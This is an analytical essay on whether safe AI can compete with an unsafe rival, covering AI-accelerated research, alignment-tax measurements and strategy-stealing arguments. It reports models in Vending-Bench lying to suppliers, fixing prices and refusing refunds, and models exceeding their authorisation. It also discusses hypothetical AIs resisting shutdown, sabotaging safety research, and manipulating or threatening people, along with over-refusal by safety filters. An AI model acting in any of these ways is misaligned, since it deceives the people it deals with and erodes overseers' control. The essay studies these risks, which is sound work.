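In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were. Leading a task means roughly that Claude does most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully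 autonomously.

Besides the problem that Claude was rating Claude, the share of tasks done by AI doesn't measure how much faster progress goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the code, human review became the bottleneck.

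Between August and October, a small METR team tried to measure the pace of progress directly. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

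The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. The drop to 1.4 might mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, which would make its lead worth more. It might also just reflect that METR saw results for Anthropic's unreleased models and presumably not for anyone else's.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the hoarding of ideas in Kokotajlo's model, and Anthropic evidently thinks some of its lead depends on keeping such information secret.

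A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability depends on both computing power and the quality of algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to

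√(research labour × computing power for experiments).

With no extra computing power, research labour has to increase four to nine times, the square of two to three. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The same formula suggests that parity on benchmarks may not last. A follower with an equally good model and equally productive researchers, but a tenth of the computing power for experiments, would improve its algorithms at √0.1, or about a third, of the leader's rate. If AIs do the research and the follower can run only a tenth as many, its rate falls to a tenth of the leader's. The measured lags have not grown dramatically, so followers must have made up for much of this disadvantage so far by copying and distilling.

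METR's result changed some forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4%. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

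Several of their methods extend recent trends, which could change. An extrapolation of researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028 instead, and they acknowledge that such reports may be too optimistic.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that their probabilities weren't very far apart and that even a 20% chance required a serious plan.

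If Erdil's median is right, a lead of a few months will probably be worth little for years, and followers will have many chances to catch up. The contest version of the second system argument could weaken as early as 2027 if the AI Futures Project is right and the leader keeps its gains to itself. It may be hard to tell in time which forecast is right. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

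### Less time to make the leader safe

Rapid self-improvement gives the leader a larger advantage, but it leaves less time to find out whether the leading system is safe. Suppose an AI's failures are survivable at one level of capability and fatal at 16 times that level. The developer has 16 months between those levels to notice and fix problems if capability doubles every four months, but only eight weeks if it doubles every two weeks.

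The leader could use its advantage to stop and check. If it pauses for *P* months while the follower continues, its remaining advantage is 2^((*L* − *P*)/*d*), so it can pause for *L* − *d* months and still be twice as capable as the follower. With a four-month lead, it cannot pause at all if capability doubles every four months, but it can pause for three and a half months if capability doubles every two weeks. A leader that is willing to stop therefore has more time for safety in the faster world, as long as its lead is still four months.

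If AI development speeds up eightfold for everyone, a four-month lead shrinks to two weeks. The leader is still twice as capable as its rival, but a three-month safety test no longer fits into the time before the rival reaches the leader's current level.

AI could speed up safety research as well. If AI makes capability research eight times as fast and safety research only four times as fast, each doubling of capability comes with half as much safety work as before. Some safety tests are hard to speed up, such as watching how a system behaves over several months of real use. The AIs doing the research would also be the ones whose safety is in question. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is least certain about whether alignment can be solved once AI fully improves itself, because rare failures could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. Lifland and colleagues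 think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

They also expect that if a US company trains one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights. A thief with the weights starts with no lag in ability. If it has less computing power, only that would still hold it back.

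## What safety costs a system that has to compete

A rival that has caught up with the safe system may gain an advantage by operating without the same restrictions. The few disadvantages of restrictions that researchers have measured are mostly small, and in one business simulation the model that made the most money never lied. But nobody has measured the disadvantage for an advanced AI in a fight, where it could be much larger.

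### The best option in a restricted set

Dynomight gives a reason to expect safety to make an AI somewhat less effective. Safe AIs are a subset of all AIs, so the most effective safe AI can at best tie with the most effective AI of any kind. Similarly, a driver who avoids motorways can't beat the fastest route, and ties with it only if that route uses no motorway.

However, developers don't find the most effective AI. They try a limited number of designs and keep the best. Suppose designs are spread evenly over a scale of effectiveness from 0 to 100. The best of *n* random designs then scores an average of

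100*n* / (*n* + 1),

so a careless developer who tries nine gets 90. Suppose a careful developer has to avoid every design above 95 because those are all dangerous. With nine tries, the careful developer averages 85.5. With 19 tries the average is 90.25, slightly more than the careless rival's, so a bigger budget can make up for losing the best designs.

If the safety rules instead exclude the worst half of the designs, perhaps because those behave unpredictably, the best of nine tries scores 95 on average. The best possible design is the same as before, but the careful developer wastes no tries on bad ones. Real safety rules probably exclude some designs of both kinds, so we can't tell from the fact about sets who ends up with the better system.

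Having fewer options can also help an AI when people respond to what it is able to do. Suppose a company is deciding whether to give an AI access to its accounts. An AI with access earns 3 by working honestly or 5 by stealing, and an AI without access earns nothing. If the company can tell which AIs can't steal, it gives access only to those. They earn 3, and an AI that could steal earns nothing. Removing a restriction from an AI therefore won't always make it more effective. This is consistent with the fact about sets, because the AI that can't steal is also one of the AIs that somebody could build.

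### Where the costs come from

Safety work starts to slow a developer before its system is finished, because extra training and testing take computing power, staff and time. If two developers quadruple their computing power every year and one spends 5% of it on safety, that developer falls about two weeks behind the other.

A developer may also deliberately make a system less capable, for example by leaving detailed knowledge of viruses out of its training. The system is then less able to make a pathogen, but probably also worse at designing a vaccine.

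Waiting for human approval slows a fast AI proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions that take a second each, and has to wait ten minutes for a person to approve every hundredth one. The job takes 117 minutes instead of 17, or seven times as long. If each decision takes a tenth of a second, the job takes 102 minutes instead of less than two, or 61 times as long.

Rules against certain actions matter most when the opponent doesn't have to follow them. A guardian that must never break into other people's computers can't disable a dangerous AI on a rented server, even if it knows how to get in.

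A safe system's reluctance to risk people's lives is its hardest disadvantage to remove. Suppose a hostile AI is running on a hospital's computers, and cutting the power would stop it but kill some of the patients. A safe system would hesitate, and the hostile AI might have chosen the hospital for that reason. Better engineering could reduce other disadvantages by speeding up approvals or making training cheaper, but a system that no longer cared about the patients would hardly count as safe.

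### Four restricted guardians

Dynomight considers four ways to restrict a guardian AI and expects each to lose to an AI without the restriction.

A *bounded* guardian is an AI with limited capabilities. If its general intelligence is limited, a dangerous AI without limits would very likely outsmart it, but only once somebody had built an AI that exceeded the limit. A developer could instead limit only certain abilities. A guardian that can't design pathogens might still be excellent at protecting computer networks.

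A *genie* only follows orders, so if people have to notice each threat and order a response, it will often be too late against an opponent that pursues its own goals. They could instead give it a standing order, such as to keep intruders out of a network. A broader order lets the genie act with less waiting, but also leaves more decisions to it. With a broad enough order, the genie is practically an agent, and restricting it to following orders no longer protects anybody.

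An *oracle* only answers questions. Dynomight remarks that it couldn't beat an agent at StarCraft, a strategy game in which good players act several times a second. A person relaying the oracle's advice would be far too slow. That delay wouldn't matter in correspondence chess, where players have days to think. A lot of defensive work is more like correspondence chess, because people could ask an oracle to find flaws in their software or to design vaccines long before anybody attacked.

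A *boxed* guardian has restricted access to the outside world, so it can't stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes unless its box is inside the network it has to protect. People could put it there and cut its other connections, but it could then defend only that network.

All four guardians do badly in a fast fight against an AI that is already loose. They look much more useful if people have time to prepare with their help. Dynomight's examples therefore depend both on the restrictions and on attack being faster than defence.

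Dynomight then imagines a guardian with almost no restrictions. It controls all the weapons systems, monitors living things around the world and can release a virus to counter an engineered plague. To keep it safe, a less powerful AI supervises it, or people inspect its inner workings. This guardian would react much faster, but its supervisors would have to catch any serious mistake before it acted. If they made it wait for their checks, it would lose some of that speed.

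### What developers have measured

Early measurements of the alignment tax are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 OpenAI found that training GPT-3 with human feedback lowered its scores on some reading and translation tests. Mixing in some of the original training reversed most of the loss. The same year, Anthropic found that similar training made small models worse at standard tests but large ones slightly better. Both companies were mostly teaching models to be helpful and polite, which is different from removing a dangerous skill.

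Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better example, because the company tested it both with and without the hacking material that it cut from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
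| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's model unintentionally learned to hack from security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The hacking test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice.

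The data cuts roughly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it behind DeepSeek's model, but it kept 83% of the improvement over K3. The loss would be more serious in a long attack. If an attack needed five such exploits in a row, each independent of the others, the version without the cuts would succeed 61% of the time and the released version 35%.

The cuts don't seem to have hurt ordinary coding much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The version without the cuts might have scored higher, but the loss can't have been very large if the result is this close to the best.

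A guardian that lost hacking skill in training would be worse at part of its job, because defenders use the same skill to find and fix flaws. Moonshot itself argues that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. The guardian's opponent would not have this handicap.

Anthropic restricts access instead of weakening the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are identical except for limits on what Fable's users can do. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model "that we've made safe for general use". It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). Fable 5.2 is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

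Much of the burden of this approach falls on harmless users. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake. When dangerous requests are rare, even a good filter can block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches every dangerous request but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

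Anthropic can still use the model without Fable's limits in its own research. In a race with another lab, these safeguards therefore reduce its revenue somewhat but its capability little or not at all. But they mainly protect against dangerous users, and limiting what customers can ask wouldn't make a model with dangerous aims safe inside the company.

### Competing for customers and votes

Competition can also weaken good behaviour that a model already has. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

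For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of them preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the results for falsehoods and other harms.

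The table gives the results for the version that included the audience's thoughts. An equally persuasive model would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
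| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a model advertised a sports watch's protective case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

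The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300.

Such a small increase can't explain much of Llama's success in sales. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points Llama gained. The rest must have come from better writing or from exaggerations that GPT-4o missed. For Qwen's social media posts, the extra falsehoods could explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points.

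The experiment is therefore good evidence that training a model to win can make it less honest, but weak evidence that honest models lose. To measure how much honesty reduces a model's chances of winning, researchers would need to train another model just as hard to win while penalising it for every falsehood.

The simulated audience was fairly realistic in one respect. Real people to whom El and Zou showed 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did.

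### Running a vending machine

Newer and much more capable models have competed in Vending-Bench, a business simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs. Each model starts with a vending machine and $500, and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. It buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and deals with complaints. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

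Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the September results, in which GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games with an average of $10,530, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

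Lying sometimes saved money. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a discount. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which cut the cost of a soda by about a quarter.

The results of the solo games make it harder to argue that dishonesty wins overall:

| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Behaviour in Vending-Bench |
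|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected every cartel |

Opus 5.5 considered joining a cartel about thirty times and always decided against it. It also earned less than Opus 5. Something other than refusing to join cartels must explain the gap in the solo games, because a model playing alone has no competitors to form a cartel with.

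Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", had looked like a clear case of safety costing money. Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices, but it no longer lied or sought power as earlier Claude models had. It lost to GPT-5.5 and the less honest Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Most of Opus 4.8's mistakes had no obvious connection to honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document around a hundred times. It did much better when Andon Labs told it to think less, and the company suspects that long reasoning had filled up its memory and made it forget things. Honesty may still have hurt it in negotiations, where Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

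In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without lying, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). But good behaviour doesn't always carry over to the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 returned to tactics that Opus 4.8 had mostly dropped. In one game, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. GPT-6 Sol was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

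These simulations are useful for finding out whether models cheat when cheating might be profitable, but they are much weaker evidence about a contest between advanced systems. Every player starts with the same $500, and none can hack into a competitor's computer or cut off its electricity. A model that cheats risks nothing worse than a low balance, whereas a real company could face a lawsuit. Andon Labs also notes that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, which may have made it more willing to fix prices.

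The measured disadvantage of honesty could also grow as models improve. A model that lies clumsily gains little from lying, so it loses little by being honest, but a system that could reliably fool experts would give up much more.

### How being unsafe can cost more

Customers want reliable systems, sometimes enough to accept slower ones. Suppose an agent does $10 worth of work per task, but once in every thousand tasks it destroys data worth $20,000. On average, its owner loses $10 per task. A slower agent that does $8 worth of work per task and never destroys anything is the better choice.

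OpenAI's newest models suggest that safety and ability can improve together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed about half the time per task. Safety training may still have lowered Astra's scores, but if so, the newer model's many other improvements more than made up for the loss.

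People will also give more access to a system they trust. This matters especially for a guardian, which may need access to power grids, laboratories and military networks. An unsafe AI would have to break in or pretend to be safe. Since researchers can't yet reliably tell whether an AI is only pretending, a safe system might not get the full benefit of being trustworthy.

Trustworthy systems can also make agreements that last. In an Arena game with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it (Vending Times, 2026, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*). Customers presumably benefited when the deal collapsed. But several AIs trying to contain an attack would need to rely on one another's promises, which unsafe AIs might find difficult.

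An unsafe AI may also work against its own developer. It might hide its mistakes, sabotage research that could make its successor safer, or use computing power for its own purposes. The careless developer then has to spend time checking its work or accept results that may be wrong. An AI that wants to take over has to hide that goal from everyone, including its developer, which limits how quickly it can gather resources.

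An unsafe system would also face its own alignment problem. To become much more powerful, it may have to build a more capable successor, which might not share its aims. If each generation had a 30% chance of losing the original aims, they would survive three generations only 34% of the time. An AI that cared about those aims would have a reason to go slowly or stop. A safe system and its developers, by contrast, might already have methods for making a successor safe.

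This disadvantage has limits. An AI can copy itself exactly without solving any alignment problem, and enough copies might be all it needs. It might also be reckless enough to build a successor without solving the problem, or it might find the problem easier than humans do because it understands its own design.

The disadvantages of being unsafe add up over months or years of business, cooperation and research, so they mostly weaken the contest version of the second system argument. They weaken the catastrophe version much less, because an AI doesn't need repeat customers or a successor to release a pathogen.

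## Whether a safe system can copy an unsafe one's strategy

If an unsafe AI finds a good way to gain money and power, a safe AI can often do the same and put the gains to better use. The best theoretical reply to the second system argument is based on this idea. It is fairly reassuring if people with safe AI hold nearly all the world's resources, but much less so if one safe system faces one equal rival.

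### Stealing a strategy in Chomp

The reply takes its name from strategy-stealing, a kind of proof that the mathematician John Nash invented in the 1940s. The game of Chomp shows how it works. Two players take turns biting a rectangular bar of chocolate with poison in its bottom left square. A player picks a square and eats every remaining square that is neither below it nor to its left. Whoever eats the poison loses.

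If the bar has more than one square, the first player can always win. Suppose the first player starts by eating only the top right square. If that move wins, the proof is done. If it doesn't, the second player has a winning reply. But any reply would also have removed the top right square, so the first player could have started with that bite and left the same bar.

The proof doesn't show which bite wins. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) proves that, in a broad class of games that includes Chomp, finding the winning move is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A player who knows that a winning strategy exists may therefore still lose because they can't find it.

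### What a majority can guarantee

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor applied a related idea to games with many players. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total. Each player's share depends on everyone's choices and perhaps on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if players who swap places and choices also swap shares.

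Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. The coalition forms *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each group independently chooses its actions the same way the opponents do. By symmetry, the opponents and each of these groups expect the same share, so the opponents can't expect more than 1/*k*. The coalition doesn't need to know the unknown fact, because a copied strategy works as well as the original.

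| Coalition's share of the players | Share of the total it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 0% |

A majority that starts with 60% of the resources can't always end up with 60%. Suppose five players each have a slice of cake and choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour lose their slices, and those who chose the other colour share all five. If two players form a coalition and choose different colours, the other three can do no better than split two and one, which leaves each side with half the cake.

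A minority has no guarantee of getting anything. Suppose everyone picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and only those who pick the most popular number get anything. If 51% of the players secretly agree on a random number, the other 49% will almost always get nothing.

Taylor's proof assumes that the majority knows how its opponents choose their actions, but not which actions they will take. Taylor also notes that copying an action may be useless in the real world. If an opponent gets rich by mining lithium on its own land, a rival that digs on different land may find nothing. The rival has to copy how the opponent turned its situation into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

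### Ninety-nine groups against one AI

Christiano (2019), in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, applied this result to a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the rest. His argument has four steps:

1. People divide their resources into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI.
2. Each group uses its own AI to find a strategy that gains as much influence as the unaligned AI's strategy does.
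3. All 100 players are now in the same position, so each expects the same share of influence over the future.
4. The shares add up to 100%, so people expect 99%.

Every step relies on an assumption. People must be able to divide their resources, but some resources, such as a chip factory, can't be usefully split. Their AIs must be as capable as the unaligned one, the game must be symmetric, and it must be impossible to shrink the total by destroying things.

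The influence that people gain also has to be *flexible*, meaning that they can decide later what to use it for. Unlike an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, people don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need resources that suit many purposes, such as money and energy. The strategy-stealing assumption, as Christiano calls it, is that any strategy an unaligned AI could use has a counterpart that would give a similarly sized group of people about as much flexible influence.

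Christiano thinks copying is most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. He also points out that a real majority can do more than copy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true, but is close enough that people can act as if it were and study the exceptions. His readers were more doubtful. The 23 who estimated the probability that it is a good enough approximation gave answers from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%.

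Even if the assumption holds, 99% is only an average. It could mean that people are certain to keep 99% of their influence, or that they have a 1% chance of losing all of it.

### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, and considers failed alignment the most important. If people can build capable AIs only with aims that nobody wants, owning most of the world's computers won't help them. In the second system argument, the first developer has either solved this problem or made its system safe by limiting its abilities. Strategy-stealing requires a system that is both aligned and as capable as the unsafe one, which is a stronger assumption.

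Some values are also easier to act on than others. It is easier to build an AI or a company that maximises clicks than one that improves people's lives, because clicks are easy to count. AIs with simple aims might also find it easier to compromise and pool their resources. Christiano suggests that people could pool theirs through a lottery. If 99 groups each put in 1% of the world's resources and one wins everything, each group's expected share is unchanged, but the winner can act on a much larger scale. A second system whose copies all share one aim would have an advantage over quarrelling companies, but unity alone probably wouldn't be enough if it controlled only 1% of resources.

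Manipulation would be more useful to an unsafe system. If a safe AI does whatever its owner wants, an opponent can change the owner's mind instead of defeating the AI. Owners could protect themselves by cutting off contact with other people, but few would want to live like that.

A second system could also make threats. Suppose it controls 1% of resources and threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If people refuse, they keep 99% when the threat is empty and nothing when it is real, so giving in is better on average if they think the threat is more than 49.5% likely to be real. If the system asks for only 10%, a chance of just over 9% is enough. Giving in could invite further demands. People can't copy the strategy because they would lose far more than the system if anyone carried out the threat.

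Destruction often hurts people more than machines. An AI could release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and Christiano expects most people would hate the extreme defence of putting themselves into storage until the danger passed. He adds that machines are vulnerable too, because they rely on complicated infrastructure. A second system that still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason not to kill them. Once it no longer needed them, or if it didn't care about its own survival, people's greater vulnerability would be the most dangerous weakness it could exploit.

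People may also use their AI badly. Christiano considers a case where an unaligned AI spends all its resources on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of theirs that way, so the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%. He considers this a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly reverse by taxing those who save. In a later comment, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". A second system could encourage this by offering attractive services.

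Scruples and laws can have a similar effect. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the owners of a defensive AI are legally responsible for what it does, so they may not be allowed to stop an AI that ignores the law. A majority could change the law to solve this, but a single company could not.

The other failures on Christiano's list, such as values changing between human generations, have little to do with a second system.

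### Following orders and planning ahead

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected in a comment on Christiano's post that obedience might make an AI uncompetitive. Christiano hoped to build AI that follows its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. But users often misjudge what will matter later. An AI that defers to their mistaken judgments may lose to one that plans decades ahead, and users can't copy the other AI's strategy if they don't understand it.

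Christiano replied that he meant preferences closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company", which would leave the choice of business to the AI. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using a narrow meaning to argue that the AI would be safe and a broad one to argue that it would be competitive.

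Christiano answered that the narrow versions were intermediate steps in training. The finished AI would act on what its user would want after careful reflection, and would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were worth having. It could also find strategies with a method as good as an opponent's, so it wouldn't have to watch the opponent and copy its moves.

Dai wasn't convinced, and compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may realise that the opponent is gaining better positions, but can only respond by handing every move to another AI that simply tries to win. Christiano had already said he didn't have time to continue the discussion.

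The chess example is strongest when decisions are fast or too complicated to explain. The owner then has to delegate so much that the AI becomes like Dynomight's genie given a very broad order.

An AI that acts on its owner's considered wishes could resist being switched off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the owner, after thinking it over, would want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that people might want to guarantee that the off switch works, as a precaution. His reply to Dai therefore depends on an AI that can judge its owner's considered wishes very accurately, and building one would mean solving much of the alignment problem.

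### Values that favour growth

Even a perfectly aligned AI could lose if its owner's values were a disadvantage. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour and the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values. Similarly, people could lose every job to AI and still keep their influence, as long as the AIs worked for them.

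Carlsmith then asks whether good values might lose anyway. He sets aside arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, because all sides have a reason to agree to stop. An AI with what he calls "locust-like" values has no such reason, because it wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted paperclips would agree not to do this, because it needs the galaxy's matter for paperclips.

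Whether locusts would win depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space, which nobody knows. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier at perhaps 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value.

Carlsmith admits that his example is "a little cheat-sy", because he chose the opponent's values to give it an advantage. A careless developer would be unlikely to produce exactly those values, and competition for galaxies is a long way off. But a second system could benefit much sooner from being willing to lie, accept enormous suffering or act without thinking. Carlsmith suggests that the best futures would require strict limits on some kinds of competition, though he worries that whoever enforced them could become a tyrant or stop progress.

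*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a simple model of what AIs give up by caring about people. Aligned AIs give people part of their resources, while misaligned ones keep everything except what they expect to lose in penalties. If aligned AIs give away 10% and people catch one misaligned AI in five, the penalty has to be half the misaligned AI's resources to remove its advantage.

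Suppose there are no penalties, and giving away 10% makes the aligned AIs grow at 90% of the misaligned AI's rate. If they start with 99 times its resources, the misaligned AI catches up after its resources double about 66 times (log₂(99)/0.1). That would multiply its resources by almost 10^20, so growth would probably run into physical limits first. If the aligned AIs gave away half, it would need only about 13 doublings.

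### An equal rival and a small newcomer

A disadvantage that is minor for safe systems with a large majority of resources can therefore be disastrous for a safe system that only equals its unsafe rival. The table shows the share of influence that the safe side can expect to end up with in some of these examples, both when it is a single system with half of all resources and when it is a group of systems with 99%.

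| Situation | Safe side starts with 50% | Safe side starts with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-stealing works perfectly | 50% | 99% |
| Safe side uses only a tenth of its resources to compete | 9% | 91% |
| Safe side grows at 90% of the rival's rate until the rival has doubled ten times | 33% | 98% |
| Unsafe system has an even chance of destroying everything | 25% | 50% |

Against an equal rival, even perfect strategy-stealing gives the safe system an expected share of only 50%. That could mean a permanent division of the world or an even chance of controlling all of it. If the safe system falls slightly behind, Taylor's theorem no longer guarantees it anything. The contest version of the second system argument remains strong in this case.

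A newcomer with 1% of resources is in a much weaker position, provided that the majority's AIs are safe and their owners cooperate. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was puzzled about how people could end up controlling 99% of resources and unaligned AI only 1%. The one route he could see resembled the second system problem, in that AI improves gradually, people mostly solve alignment, and then somebody builds an unaligned AI by accident or on purpose.

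The safe share could easily be smaller. If four equally large labs lead the field and three have safe systems, the safe side has 75% and can guarantee 75% under Taylor's assumptions. If only one has a safe system, it has 25% and can guarantee nothing, because the other three might work together against it. Persuading other labs to adopt working safety methods also gives the safe side a larger share against any unsafe systems that remain.

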